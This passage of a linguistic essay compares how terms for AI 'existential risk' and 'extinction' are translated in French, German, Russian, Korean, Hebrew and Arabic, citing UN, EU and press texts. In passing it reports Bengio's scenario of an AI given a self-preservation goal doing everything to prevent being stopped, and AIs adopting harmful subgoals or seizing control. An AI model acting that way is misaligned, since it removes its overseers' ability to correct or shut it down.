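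*Risque majeur* has an official meaning in France. Civil protection officials use it for floods, earthquakes, burst dams and industrial accidents, which are rare but too large for ordinary services to handle. Town halls publish leaflets on the *risques majeurs* in their area. Like the Chinese insurers' word 巨灾, it suggests a disaster that the authorities have a plan for. Elsewhere it may mean only “serious risk”. *Intelligence artificielle des experts sonnent l'alarme*, an article in the Cairo French-language newspaper Le Progrès Égyptien, reports that the signatories of the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI research warned of *risques majeurs pour l'humanité*. The phrase in the English letter is “profound risks to society and humanity”.

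| French | Who uses it | What an ordinary reader is likely to understand | Any room for outcomes with survivors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *risque existentiel* | Researchers, campaigners, the Canadian government | A threat to survival, or a doubt about the meaning of life, depending on context | Yes |
| *risque d'extinction* | Campaigners and their critics | Everyone dies | None |
| *risque de catastrophe planétaire* | French Wikipedia, Betga | A disaster on a world scale, perhaps an environmental one | Yes, even if they recover |
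| *risque majeur* | French civil protection, a Quebec research network, the press | A flood or factory explosion, or any serious risk | Yes |

The third column is a judgement based on everyday usage. Writers can also use verbs instead of the four nouns, which avoids confusion with questions about the meaning of life. Storchan (2026) introduces the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to readers of the journal *Le Grand Continent* with the headline that we are creating something capable of replacing us, *voire de nous détruire* (“or even of destroying us”).

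### The title of the French Wikipedia article

French Wikipedia's article on existential risk from artificial general intelligence appears to be titled *Risque de catastrophe planétaire lié à l'intelligence artificielle générale*, though its opening sentence gives *risque existentiel* first and *risque de catastrophe planétaire* as the alternative. Graph Search, a site run by EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, reproduces both the title and the sentence.

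The sentence then defines both as the risk of human extinction or of another worldwide catastrophe that is *irréversible*. This definition is narrower than the title, since a pandemic from which the survivors recovered would be a *catastrophe planétaire* but not an irreversible one. Readers who see only the title in search results will expect a milder subject than the article describes. The sentence also calls the link between AI and the risk hypothetical, so it expresses doubt twice.

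The copy has no date and doesn't include the editors' discussion, so the live article may have a different title by now, and the reasons for this one are uncertain. The opening words, *Les risque existentiel*, put a plural article before a singular noun. Rewriting a sentence often leaves errors like this, so an editor may have changed the terminology. The site's general entry, EPFL's *Risque de catastrophe planétaire*, has the same name without the reference to AI, and an editor could have chosen this title just to make the two match, without any concern about existentialism.

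### Explaining the term to newcomers

*Anthropocène et risque existentiel* is a Université de Bordeaux lesson by Vanderlinden, who hopes students will learn *les mots justes*, the right words, for the age in which humans are changing the planet. Students begin by closing their eyes and imagining a meteorite destroying the Earth, as in *Don't Look Up*. Vanderlinden adds that some disaster films are metaphors for *la difficulté de l'existence*, “the difficulty of existence”, such as Lars von Trier's *Melancholia*, in which a planet hits the Earth and the heroine suffers from severe depression. Students then imagine a misaligned AI taking power over *nos existences*, as in *Terminator* or *The Matrix*, and finally humanity stuck for ever in something like the Stone Age.

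Vanderlinden's remark about *Melancholia* shows how close the two senses are in French, but not that anyone confuses them, since he is describing a film and defines *risque existentiel* a few minutes later. He asks whether the end of humanity means the disappearance of the species or of an idea of what the species is. He answers that humanity is a potential, so a large and permanent loss of that potential is the end of humanity. By his definition, an existential risk has to affect the whole planet and every later generation, and extinction is only one example.

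Vanderlinden's other new term is *aléas existentiels*. French specialists distinguish the *aléa* (the dangerous event, such as a flood) from the *risque* (the event combined with what it may damage), so *aléas existentiels* are meteorites, nuclear winters and misaligned AIs. In ordinary French, *les aléas de l'existence* are the ups and downs of life, so a student who missed the definition could think the term meant personal troubles such as divorce and redundancy. This is a better example of the philosophical echo than the film, because here the everyday meaning attaches to the technical term itself.

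By the end of the lesson, Vanderlinden has moved some way from Bostrom's view. He reports Karin Kuhlemann's argument that spectacular, “sexy” dangers such as meteorites and misaligned AI attract the most attention, while slow environmental damage bores people. Humanity might survive that damage, and he thinks the best reason to fight it is the suffering it causes. He wants humanity to save its dignity as well as its existence by keeping its capacity for empathy and solidarity. Here *humanité* means humaneness as much as the human species, as “humanity” can in English. His view comes from his ethics and his subject, climate and ecology, and he gives no sign that the word *existentiel* led him to it.

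UVSQ, the university at Versailles, also used the cinema, linking *risques existentiels* to popular films rather than to Sartre. In October 2025 it announced a session that would analyse films about misaligned AI and then compare them with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (UVSQ, 2025).

Pause IA's *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques*, a list of scientists' estimates of the chance of disaster, uses *existentiel* to cover what English-speaking specialists call global catastrophic risk. The group writes that p(doom) mostly refers to an AI taking control of humanity but also includes other *risques qualifiés d'existentiels* ("risks described as existential"), such as a biological weapon that wipes out a large part of the population or a cyberattack that makes society collapse. Bostrom would call these existential only if humanity never recovered. The group warns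 that the scientists on the list don't all use the same definition.

### The Canadian government's paper

In May 2023, Policy Horizons Canada (Horizons de politiques Canada), the federal government's centre for studying possible futures, published a paper in English as *Global existential risks* and in French as *Risques existentiels mondiaux*. The paper's contents are not necessarily the government's view. The first sentence of the French matches the English almost word for word. According to both, existential risks could (*pourraient*) destroy all human life or permanently limit humanity's development.

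The paper reports growing scepticism about existential risks, their *fondements philosophiques* (“philosophical foundations”) and the motives of some prominent supporters. The foundations are longtermism, the view that future people matter as much as present ones, as both versions explain one page earlier. A French reader who saw only the sentence about scepticism could easily think of existentialism instead. The controversies that the paper mentions are also unrelated to vocabulary. It links to news reports about a racist email that Bostrom sent in the 1990s and about Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency businessman who funded longtermist causes.

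The two versions differ more in the sentences around the term than in the term itself:

- Longtermism is the foundation for “many of those” sounding the alarm in English. The French drops “many” and applies it to everyone who does so.
- Distant threats “require action in the present” in English, from a longtermist point of view. In French they require *une action immédiate*.
- The field's leading thinkers “have made a strong case” that the threats are real. In French, *ils ont démontré*, “they have demonstrated”, that the threats are real.

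The third change is the largest. The English says that a case persuaded some important people, while the French treats the matter as proved, even though critics raise serious doubts in the next sentence. This was probably a mistake, because the next phrase, "strong enough to get the attention of policy makers", describes the case in English but seems to describe the *action* in French.

Some other word choices are odd rather than strong. “Unstoppable” pandemics become *irrépressibles*, a word used for laughter and urges. “Runaway” climate change is *incontrôlable* in one place, which is acceptable, but in another the translator wrote that climate change is not yet a « fugue ». *Fugue* means a piece of music or a teenager's running away from home. The usual French term is *emballement*, which is also used for a horse bolting.

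The French is clearer than the English in one endnote. The English note says that the line “between these types of threats” is clearer in theory than in practice, but does not specify the types. The French note names them as existential risks, which cause a permanent decline of civilisation, and catastrophic risks (*risques catastrophiques mondiaux*), which can destroy modern civilisation. By these definitions, the difference is whether the damage is permanent.

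### What the critics object to

French-speaking critics of extinction warnings mostly object to the claim and to the people who promote it. In *Les risques de l'IA*, a study for the French foreign policy institute Ifri, Pajot (2024) calls extinction by AI a *prétendu* (“so-called”) risk. He argues that organisations funded by technology billionaires lobby for attention to it, which conveniently distracts regulators from present problems such as taxation and social harm. He finds it incoherent that Elon Musk and Sam Altman warn of general AI while racing to build it.

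Pajot himself uses *menace existentielle* and *risques existentiels* without comment, but he shows his doubt by using the conditional when he writes of the existential risks that AI *ferait peser* on the human species. French journalists use the conditional for claims they don't vouch for, as English journalists use “allegedly”. Translating *ferait peser* back into English as “would pose” would lose the scepticism.

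People's motives for giving a warning don't settle whether it is true. Pajot also relied partly on the weakness of early 2024 models, which he thought still failed at some fairly elementary problems, and that part of his argument has become much less convincing. His argument about motives is stronger where it concerns particular rules. He suspects that licences, compulsory declarations and limits on openly published models would protect the leading companies from smaller rivals.

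Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montreal, supports rules of that kind. In *Dialogues interdisciplinaires* (2024), from Obvia, a Quebec research network on the social effects of AI, he proposes that governments register very large models that can program beyond a certain level, and that nobody distribute them on the internet. But he shares Pajot's fear of concentrated power. He wants compulsory audits of companies and a network of publicly funded non-profit laboratories to give the public an alternative to the companies Pajot distrusts.

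Obvia's document grew out of a panel in Montreal in August 2023 and includes two sceptics. Jocelyn Maclure, a philosopher at McGill University, writes that recent progress gives no reason to think an uncontrollable superintelligence is imminent or even plausible, and doubts that entities without a will of their own would try to dominate humanity. Caroline Lequesne, a law lecturer at Université Côte d'Azur in France, accepts that the darkest scenarios are possible and perhaps probable, but fears that the present will be sacrificed to a hypothetical future while deepfake pornography and the manipulation of public opinion go on.

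Bengio has an answer to each. He thinks the simplest catastrophe does not require an AI to develop a will by itself, because some people already say openly that they want to give a powerful AI the goal of preserving itself. Such an AI would do everything to prevent anyone from stopping it. On priorities, he wants laws to cover all current and anticipated harms, with closer scrutiny for the more serious ones. Maclure also judged what was plausible from the AI of that time, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

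Neither sceptic mentions the word *existentiel*, and Bengio avoids it in his answers on risk, power, democracy and cybersecurity, which he wrote in French. He refers instead to risks to *la survie de la démocratie et de l'humanité*. The phrase is easy to understand, and because it names democracy as well as humanity, it also covers a future in which people survive under a tyranny, whether or not the tyranny is permanent.

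The panel's title uses *risques majeurs*. Maclure also calls the risks of existing systems *majeurs*, meaning discrimination, loss of privacy and disinformation, so he and Bengio can both accept the title without agreeing on whether anyone might die. Obvia's *Interdisciplinary Dialogues*, the English edition, also has "major risks", so the choice is not specific to French. Obvia's *Conference-discussion*, the English notice for the event, was more alarming below the title, where it mentioned "catastrophic risks" and threats to the survival of humanity.

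Yann Le Cun, France's best-known sceptic, also disputes the claim rather than the term. According to Pause IA's list, Le Cun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, considers such a disaster less likely than an asteroid strike.

### France and Quebec

These texts are too few to show a national difference. In France, Vanderlinden, Pajot and Pause IA write *risque existentiel*, while in Quebec Obvia prefers *risques majeurs*. But the Canadian federal government writes *risques existentiels mondiaux*, and the official sense of *risque majeur* comes from French civil protection. Schooling is also unlikely to create a difference. Philosophy is compulsory in the last year of the general *lycée* in France and in Quebec's French-language colleges, so many readers in both places will have come across Sartre.

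Canadian French depends more visibly on English. Obvia notes that Bengio wrote his opening essay in English, and that two other panellists wrote all their answers in English. The translated essay describes risks that could be *catastrophiques à l'échelle mondiale* and a loss of control over the future of humanity, which is close to the standard English vocabulary. Bengio uses *survie* when he writes directly in French, though two texts by one author can't show what French writers in general prefer.

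### The echo of existentialism

None of these French texts shows that the association with existentialism hurt the reception of *risque existentiel*. Good evidence would be a critic calling the phrase obscure or pretentious, a newspaper correcting its readers' misunderstanding, or a survey asking people what they took it to mean. The critics here understood the term and rejected the forecast. But they are specialists, and a reader who took the phrase for a remark about the human condition might have stopped reading.

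The clearest shift in meaning from survival to a way of living came with the plainer word, *extinction*. In her introduction to the Montreal dialogue, Obvia's director, Lyse Langlois, mentions sensitivity, free will, empathy and imagination, then asks whether AI carries a *risque d'extinction des caractéristiques humaines*, “a risk of extinction of human characteristics”. She adds that the panellists did not answer directly and that the question remains speculative. Her worry resembles the one Eisikovits called existential in English. She also reports that the discussions showed the importance of using the right terms, but doesn't say which terms were wrong.

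## Existential risk in German, Russian, Korean, Hebrew and Arabic

German, Russian, Korean, Hebrew and Arabic can all translate “existential risk” word for word, as French does with *risque existentiel*, but the adjective's everyday use varies among them. German speakers often use *existenziell* about money. Koreans know 실존적 mainly from philosophy, while Russians may associate their adjective with philosophy or with a threat to their country. In Hebrew and Arabic, the adjective usually follows the word for “threat” and describes a threat to a state or a people.

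The last column of this glossary is a judgement based on everyday usage.

| Language | Term | Literal meaning | What an ordinary reader is likely to think of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | *existenzielles Risiko* | existential risk | A danger to somebody's livelihood or survival |
| German | *Aussterben* | dying out | A species disappearing, perhaps slowly |
| German | *Auslöschung* | extinguishing | Something wiping everyone out |
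| Russian | экзистенциальный риск (*ekzistentsialny risk*) | existential risk | Philosophy, or a danger to the country |
| Russian | угроза существованию (*ugroza sushchestvovaniyu*) | threat to the existence (of) | Whatever the next noun names may not survive |
| Russian | вымирание (*vymiranie*) | dying out | A species or population dwindling to nothing |
| Russian | уничтожение (*unichtozhenie*) | reducing to nothing | Destruction, often deliberate |
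| Korean | 실존적 위험 (*siljonjeok wiheom*) | existential danger | Something philosophical |
| Korean | 존재론적 위험 (*jonjaeronjeok wiheom*) | ontological danger | A term from a philosophy seminar |
| Korean | 멸종 (*myeoljong*) | destruction of a species | What happened to the dinosaurs |
| Hebrew | איום קיומי (*iyum kiyumi*) | existential threat | A threat to the State of Israel |
| Hebrew | הכחדה (*hakhhada*) | making extinct | The loss of a species |
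| Arabic | تهديد وجودي (*tahdid wujudi*) | existential threat | A threat to a state or a people |
| Arabic | انقراض (*inqirad*) | dying out | The loss of a species |

### The Future of Life Institute's definition

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to steer technology away from large-scale dangers, has versions of its introductory page *Existential Risk* in Chinese, French, German and Russian. Rose (2022), who listed such translations for volunteers while working at the funder Open Philanthropy, also records a Portuguese version.

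The English page begins by defining an existential risk as one that could “eliminate all of humanity”, or kill a large part of it and leave the survivors unable to rebuild society to “current standards of living”. Unlike Bostrom's definition, this one requires mass death, so it excludes a permanent tyranny that killed few people. But it also sets a lower bar for ruin, because it measures the loss against how people live now rather than against what humanity might have become. A nuclear war that killed a large part of humanity and left the survivors' descendants unable to exceed the living standards of 1950 would meet the institute's definition, though many readers wouldn't call those descendants' lives ruined.

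The institute thinks climate change alone is unlikely to be existential, though the resulting shortages could make nuclear war or pandemics more likely. It also warns that someone could “accidentally or intentionally” release an AI system that eliminates humanity.

A definition like this keeps the adjective from misleading readers. All the target languages have ordinary words for killing, surviving and rebuilding, so a German reader expecting advice about debt would learn the actual subject from the first sentence. The definition also affects the choice of word for extinction. "Eliminate" describes something done to humanity, so *Auslöschung* fits better than *Aussterben* in German, and уничтожение fits better than вымирание in Russian.

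### German

The German word *Existenz* means both existence and livelihood. An *Existenzgründer* is someone who starts a business, the *Existenzminimum* is the least a person needs to live on, and *Existenzangst* can be dread at the human condition or worry about paying the rent. The adjective *existenziell* has the same range. *Existenzielle Sorgen* are usually money worries, while an *existenzielle Krise* may be a looming bankruptcy or a loss of meaning. An *existenzielle Bedrohung* ("existential threat") is generally a threat to survival, whether of a country, a species or a business.

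German auditors use a separate term, *bestandsgefährdende Risiken*, for risks that threaten a company's continued existence. The term has no philosophical associations, but it is so closely associated with annual reports that people are unlikely to use it for risks to humanity.

German academics do use the calque. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology has a project page, *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, whose full English title asks whether such AI is an existential risk. The page lists a November 2023 talk with the same title in German, ending in *ein existenzielles Risiko?* The speaker gave it at an institute for translators and interpreters in Heidelberg, but the page doesn't record whether anyone there objected to the calque. The title begins with *Unkontrollierbare künstliche Intelligenz* (“uncontrollable artificial intelligence”), so the audience is unlikely to have thought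 the talk was about risks to livelihoods.

In 2024 a German journal of technology assessment published a piece titled *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* (“Artificial intelligence out of control?”). This title is easier to understand but milder, because it mentions a cause but not the harm it might lead to, and engineers sometimes regain control of a system.

One German word for extinction is *Aussterben*, from *aus* (“out”) and *sterben* (“to die”). It is used of species, dialects and noble families, and it doesn't imply that anyone is responsible or that the process is quick. Newspapers sometimes announce that *die Deutschen sterben aus* (“the Germans are dying out”), meaning that Germans are having too few children. A headline about *das Aussterben der Menschheit* (“the extinction of humanity”) could therefore refer to humanity gradually dying out over centuries.

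*Auslöschung* comes from *auslöschen*, to put out a candle or wipe something off a board, and it implies that somebody or something does the extinguishing. It is harsher than *Aussterben* and probably closer to what is meant by a warning that AI might kill everyone. *Aussterben* is closer to the biologist's meaning of "extinction", but *Auslöschung* is also a good translation, and Thomas Bernhard's 1986 novel *Auslöschung* is called *Extinction* in English. Translators of the 2023 statement on extinction had to choose between the two words, and either was acceptable.

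The noun for “risk” matters too. Rose's list links to a German version of an article on global catastrophic biological risks, and the link uses *Gefahren* (“dangers”) instead of *Risiken*. In the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's theory, a *Risiko* is a possible harm that people attribute to a decision, and a *Gefahr* is one they attribute to their surroundings. On that view, AI is a *Risiko* for the companies that build it and a *Gefahr* for everyone else. Everyday German is less strict, but *Gefahr* still sounds closer and more physical than *Risiko*, a word that banks also use.

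### Russian

The ordinary Russian noun for existence is существование (*sushchestvovanie*), but the adjective экзистенциальный is a borrowing that most readers will know from philosophy or from экзистенциальный кризис, a crisis of meaning. Politicians also speak of an экзистенциальная угроза (existential threat), generally meaning a threat to Russia. The literal translation экзистенциальный риск can suggest either a private crisis or a national one. Unlike the German adjective, экзистенциальный doesn't suggest money, though the noun существование can, as in средства к существованию (“means of existence”, or livelihood).

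Russian officials could refer to national survival without the borrowed adjective экзистенциальный (“existential”). The 2014 military doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened само существование государства, “the very existence of the state”. The nuclear deterrence policy that Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024 lowered the threshold to a “critical threat” to sovereignty or territorial integrity. Russian readers have thus met threats to existence in the context of the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike.

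The same construction works for humanity. Alexei Turchin, a Russian writer on global risks, used it in the title of his undated translation of Bostrom's 2002 paper, *Угрозы существованию человечества* (“Threats to the existence of humanity”). The title can't be misread as being about existentialism or about Russia. The phrase угроза существованию (“threat to the existence of”) is incomplete without a noun after it, so the writer has to name the victim, which neither the calque nor the English term requires.

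In Russian, the subtitle of Bostrom's paper, “Analyzing Human Extinction Scenarios and Related Hazards”, is Анализ сценариев вымирания (“Analysis of extinction scenarios”). This omits “related hazards”, so anyone who saw only the Russian title would take the paper to be about extinction alone.

In the endnotes Turchin sometimes adds an English word in brackets where the Russian is unfamiliar, as he does for “memetic”. He doesn't do this for “existential risk”, which in one note becomes риски существованию, “risks to existence”. The phrase is awkward because угроза (“threat”) naturally takes a noun in the dative and риск (“risk”) doesn't, and here no noun shows whose existence is meant. Bostrom's vivid names are also milder in Russian. A “crunch” is a сужение (“narrowing”), and a “shriek” is a скрип (“creak”). In one note a possible shriek is called a “global catastrophe”, a looser term than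 “existential”.

### The Pact for the Future in German and Russian

World leaders adopted the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* on 22 September 2024. The UN publishes it in Russian, one of its official languages, as *Пакт во имя будущего*, and in German, which is not an official language, as *Der Zukunftspakt* (2024). Readers can compare the pact's second paragraph in both languages with the English version.

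| English | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| “rising catastrophic and existential risks” | *zunehmenden katastrophalen und existenziellen Risiken* (the same) | возрастающими катастрофическими и экзистенциальными рисками (the same) |
| “many caused by the choices we make” | *oftmals*, “often”, caused by our decisions | многие из них, “many of them”, due to our decisions |
| “we risk tipping into a future” | we are in danger of sliding (*schlittern*) into a future | we risk finding ourselves (оказаться) in the future |
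| “persistent crisis and breakdown” | *anhaltender Krisen und Zusammenbrüche*, “continuing crises and collapses” | постоянного кризиса и упадка, “constant crisis and decline” |

Both translators used the calque, and in all three languages the paragraph does not specify whose existence is at risk or from what. German readers have a particular reason to think of livelihoods, because eight paragraphs later the leaders call poverty the greatest challenge in the world. Reading the *existenziellen Risiken* as hunger and ruin would misinterpret the term, but that reading would fit much of the Pact.

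The end of the paragraph differs more. "Tipping" suggests a point after which it is hard to go back, and neither translation keeps that. The German *schlittern*, "to skid", conveys loss of control, while the Russian leaders only find themselves somewhere bad. *Zusammenbrüche*, "collapses", is at least as severe as "breakdown". The Russian упадок, "decline", is milder and is also used of late Rome. But постоянный can mean "permanent" as well as "constant", and a permanent decline is closer to Bostrom's idea of lost potential than anything in the English sentence. These differences don't show that the UN warned Russians less strongly than Germans, since the translators may have been thinking only of style.

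### Korean

Korean 실존 (*siljon*) is the same word as the Japanese 実存, written in the Korean alphabet, and 실존주의 is existentialism. The calque 실존적 위험 therefore has much the same problem as the Japanese 実存的リスク. But 실존 also has an everyday use that the Japanese word lacks. A 실존 인물 is a real person rather than a fictional character, and film publicists use the phrase for dramas based on true lives. Korean readers can therefore associate 실존 with simply existing, although the suffix 적 (“-al”) makes the philosophical sense more likely.

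존재론적 (*jonjaeronjeok*) is a worse choice because it means "ontological". 존재 is the everyday word for existence or being, and 론 means "theory", so 존재론 is ontology, the branch of philosophy that studies what there is. Korean translators of Heidegger use 존재론적 for his *ontologisch*. An "ontological danger" would be a danger to a theory of being, or at best to being in general, so the term gives ordinary readers no reason to worry about AI. The mistake is understandable, because a translator looking for an adjective based on 존재 soon finds this one.

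생존 (*saengjon*), “survival”, avoids both problems. The phrase 인류의 생존을 위협하다, “to threaten the survival of humankind”, is ordinary Korean. But like the Chinese 生存风险, it leaves out existential catastrophes that people survive.

멸종 (*myeoljong*, "extinction") is even clearer about scope, because 멸 means to destroy and 종 means a species. For a kingdom or a company, the more natural word is 멸망 (*myeolmang*), which is used for the fall of dynasties. When applied to humanity (인류), 멸종 sounds scientific and 멸망 sounds like a disaster film, but both mean that nobody is left.

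### Hebrew and Arabic

The Hebrew קיום (*kiyum*), "existence", comes from a root meaning to stand or rise, and the Arabic وجود (*wujud*) comes from a root meaning to find. The adjectives formed from these nouns apply to both national survival and personal doubt. An existential crisis is a משבר קיומי (*mashber kiyumi*) in Hebrew and an أزمة وجودية (*azma wujudiyya*) in Arabic. The Arabic adjective is more closely associated with philosophy, since existentialism is الوجودية (*al-wujudiyya*) and an existentialist is a وجودي. Hebrew uses the borrowed word אקזיסטנציאליזם for the philosophy.

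Both adjectives have a much narrower sense when used with the word for "threat". In Israeli politics איום קיומי is a fixed phrase for a threat to Israel's existence, best known from decades of argument over Iran's nuclear programme. Arabic speakers apply تهديد وجودي to a wider range of states and peoples. Egyptian officials, for example, have used it to describe Ethiopia's dam on the Blue Nile. An old slogan calls the conflict with Israel صراع وجود لا صراع حدود, "a struggle over existence, not over borders". Hebrew and Arabic speakers use the same adjective for the existence of a state and of humanity, whereas Japanese law has a separate word for the survival of the state.

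A writer can correct the scope by adding “to humanity”, לאנושות (*la-enoshut*) in Hebrew or للبشرية (*lil-bashariyya*) in Arabic. Without it, “AI is an existential threat” could easily sound like a remark about an enemy's drones. Even with it, the phrase may suggest an enemy. An existential threat in the usual sense comes from somebody who wishes a country harm, and the country responds by arming. Researchers who fear losing control of AI mostly worry about a system that wishes nobody harm and pursues some other goal, and many of them want governments to slow down. A reader who applied the usual response would want their own country to build the most powerful AI first. A survey would be needed to show whether readers reason this way. The same risk exists in English, but it is weaker.

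Using "risk" instead of "threat" would help, because סיכון קיומי (*sikun kiyumi*) in Hebrew and خطر وجودي (*khatar wujudi*) in Arabic are less associated with ministers' speeches. However, خطر means "danger" at least as much as "risk". The words for extinction do not evoke the state. Like German, both languages have different words for dying out and wiping out. Arabic انقراض (*inqirad*) is the word used for the extinction of the dinosaurs, while إبادة (*ibada*) means extermination and forms part of the term for genocide. Hebrew הכחדה (*hakhhada*) sounds more active than *inqirad* because its grammatical form means causing something to disappear, but Israelis routinely use it of endangered animals. השמדה (*hashmada*) is harsher and appears in the Hebrew for "extermination camps".

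Translating “catastrophe” into Hebrew and Arabic also needs care. The Hebrew שואה (*shoah*) and the Arabic نكبة (*nakba*) both mean “catastrophe”, but with the definite article, the Hebrew word now refers to the Holocaust and the Arabic word to the Palestinians' displacement in 1948. Translators of “catastrophic risk” can use other words, such as the borrowed adjective קטסטרופלי (*katastrofali*) in Hebrew and كارثي (*karithi*) in Arabic.

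## Public warnings of extinction and their reception abroad

Words for extinction avoid most of the misleading associations that "existential" has in other languages, and the best-known warning about AI uses the word "extinction". On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

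The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that people find it hard to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and that the short statement is meant to open up discussion. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cites a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. In the release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, uses a different phrase, warning that future AIs “could pose a threat to human existence”.

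### Why “extinction” is easier to translate

Translators can usually find a word for extinction in a dictionary, because biologists need one for the end of a species. No school of philosophy has given that word a second sense. Extinction is also a single outcome that leaves no survivors, so translators don't have to decide whether the word covers a permanent tyranny.

On 18 July 2023 the UN Security Council held its first debate on AI, and the UN published the speeches in its official languages. In the English record, the Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned of “human extinction”. The phrase is translated exactly in both the Chinese record, as 人类灭绝, and the Spanish record, the Security Council's *Mantenimiento de la paz y la seguridad internacionales* (2023), as *la extinción de la especie humana* (“the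 extinction of the human species”). Secretary-General António Guterres had spoken of “potentially catastrophic and existential risks”, but the Chinese translation, 有可能是灾难性的生存风险 (“survival risks that may be catastrophic”), merges the two kinds of risk into one.

The center's sentence also gives a translator little chance to change how likely the harm sounds. It calls extinction a "risk", without "may" or "will", so a translation could not easily lose a qualifier the way the Chinese version of the Oxford statement lost "may".

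The English statement does not specify whose extinction is meant, although readers understood it as humanity's. The phrase “from AI” is also vague, covering both an AI that kills everyone and a person who uses AI to make a plague. Many languages have no equally vague preposition, so translators have to choose a more specific one.

### Von der Leyen's speech in French, German and Italian

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the sentence to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, in the *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*. She introduced it as a recent warning from hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts. The Commission published the speech in French, German and Italian (European Commission, 2023), which allows a comparison across the three languages.

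| English | French | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| “mitigating” | *réduire*, “reducing” | *Verringerung*, “reduction” | *riduzione*, “reduction” |
| “extinction from AI” | *extinction par l'IA*, “extinction by AI” | AI *zum Aussterben des Menschen führt*, “leads to the dying out of man” | *estinzione in conseguenza dell'intelligenza artificiale*, “extinction as a consequence of artificial intelligence” |
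| “alongside” | *au même titre que*, “on the same footing as” | *neben*, “alongside” | *alla stregua di*, “on a par with” |
| “societal-scale risks” | *risques menaçant la société tout entière*, “risks threatening the whole of society” | *gesellschaftlichen Risiken*, “societal risks” | *minacce per l'intera società*, “threats to the whole of society” |

The German translators chose *Aussterben* over the more violent *Auslöschung*. AI is the subject of the verb *führt* ("leads"), which rules out the slow, blameless decline that *Aussterben* can suggest on its own. They also added *des Menschen*, so theirs is the only one of the three translations that specifies who dies out. A German naturalist would use this singular, literally "of the human being", to refer to a species.

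French *par* often marks the one who performs an action, so *extinction par l'IA* slightly suggests that the AI itself does the killing. The Italian “as a consequence of” more easily includes extinction caused by people misusing AI. Either is a fair reading of the English, and the signatories probably feared both possibilities.

All three translations of “mitigating” mean “reducing”. In risk management, mitigating a risk can mean making the event less likely or limiting the damage. Nobody can limit the damage of extinction, so only the first meaning applies, and “reducing the risk” expresses it more simply. French climate officials often use *atténuer* (“to soften”) for “mitigate”, which would have sounded odd here because it suggests making extinction less severe. A literal Chinese version would require a similar choice between 减轻 (“to lighten”), which people use for pain and burdens, and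 降低 (“to lower”), the usual verb for a probability.

The plain French word makes the warning sound a bit more routine, though the English "mitigating" is not a passionate word either. Earlier in the speech, von der Leyen defends her policy of depending less on China for trade, and the French for "de-risking" is *une réduction des risques*. Only the French uses the same root for trade and extinction. The German has *Minderung* for trade and *Verringerung* for extinction.

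The translations differ most on “societal-scale”. The term is not an everyday word in English, and its severity comes mostly from “scale”. The German leaves “scale” out, and *gesellschaftliche Risiken* alone could mean unemployment or an ageing population, but the examples that immediately follow, pandemics and nuclear war, restore most of the missing meaning. The French and Italian versions are clearer than the English because they refer to the whole of society.

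The French and Italian translations also raise AI's rank. “Alongside” puts extinction from AI on a list with pandemics and nuclear war, while *au même titre que* and *alla stregua di* put it on a level with them. The English sentence only suggests that comparison, but the organisers evidently wanted it, since the headline of their press release is “Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War”.

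These differences are small compared with the gap between the quotation and the policies that follow it in every version. Von der Leyen's first priority was to ensure that AI develops in a human-centred, transparent and responsible way. She promoted the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed before the center published its statement, and suggested an international panel on AI modelled on the one for climate science. She then announced that start-ups would get access to Europe's supercomputers to train their models. None of these measures is aimed specifically at preventing extinction, and the last would help more companies build AI.

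### How journalists retold the sentence

Journalists writing in English changed the words almost as much as the translators did. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, a *New York Times* report, opens with an “existential threat to humanity” and a “societal risk” on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars. This opening replaces “extinction” with “existential” and, like the Commission's German, drops “scale” from “societal-scale”. The Decoder, a German technology site that also publishes in English, used “Existential risk” in its headline and “extinction” only in the article. A foreign editor who worked from reports like these would have had to translate “existential”, an ambiguous adjective that the signatories had avoided.

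The Chinese site TechNode went the other way in its short English notice and made the phrase more explicit, as “global human extinction”.

The German broadcaster DW complained in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) that the signed statement “made no mention” of what the risks were or how severe the signatories thought they were. The first complaint is right, but the second is strange because extinction is about as severe as harm can be. The writer may have meant that the signatories gave no probability. To explain the risks, DW turned to Bengio's account of how an AI might come to pursue goals that clash with human interests. A person might give it a malicious or badly specified instruction, it might adopt a harmful subgoal of its own, or AIs might evolve to be selfish, as animals do.

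Bove (2023), the Chinese edition of a *Fortune* article, uses the standard term 灭绝风险, “extinction risk”, in the caption to a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman. The article also says the preamble is about how to prepare for AI's potential 灭世风险. The character 世 means “world”, and 灭世 is used for mythical floods that destroy the world. The organisers had written only of “severe risks”. The stronger phrase may come from Bove's English, since magazine writers also tend to use apocalyptic language.

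Japanese journalists could translate "extinction" as the sober 絶滅 or the more dramatic 滅亡. The rest of the sentence is easier to translate into Japanese than into French. "Extinction from AI" can be translated literally as AIによる絶滅, and because による can mean either "by" or "because of", the translator can leave open whether the AI acts alone. "Societal-scale" can become 社会規模の, which keeps the word for "scale".

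### Zeng Yi in *Global Times* and at the Security Council

According to TechNode, three researchers in China had signed by the day after publication: Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi. The center's list now also includes Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute.

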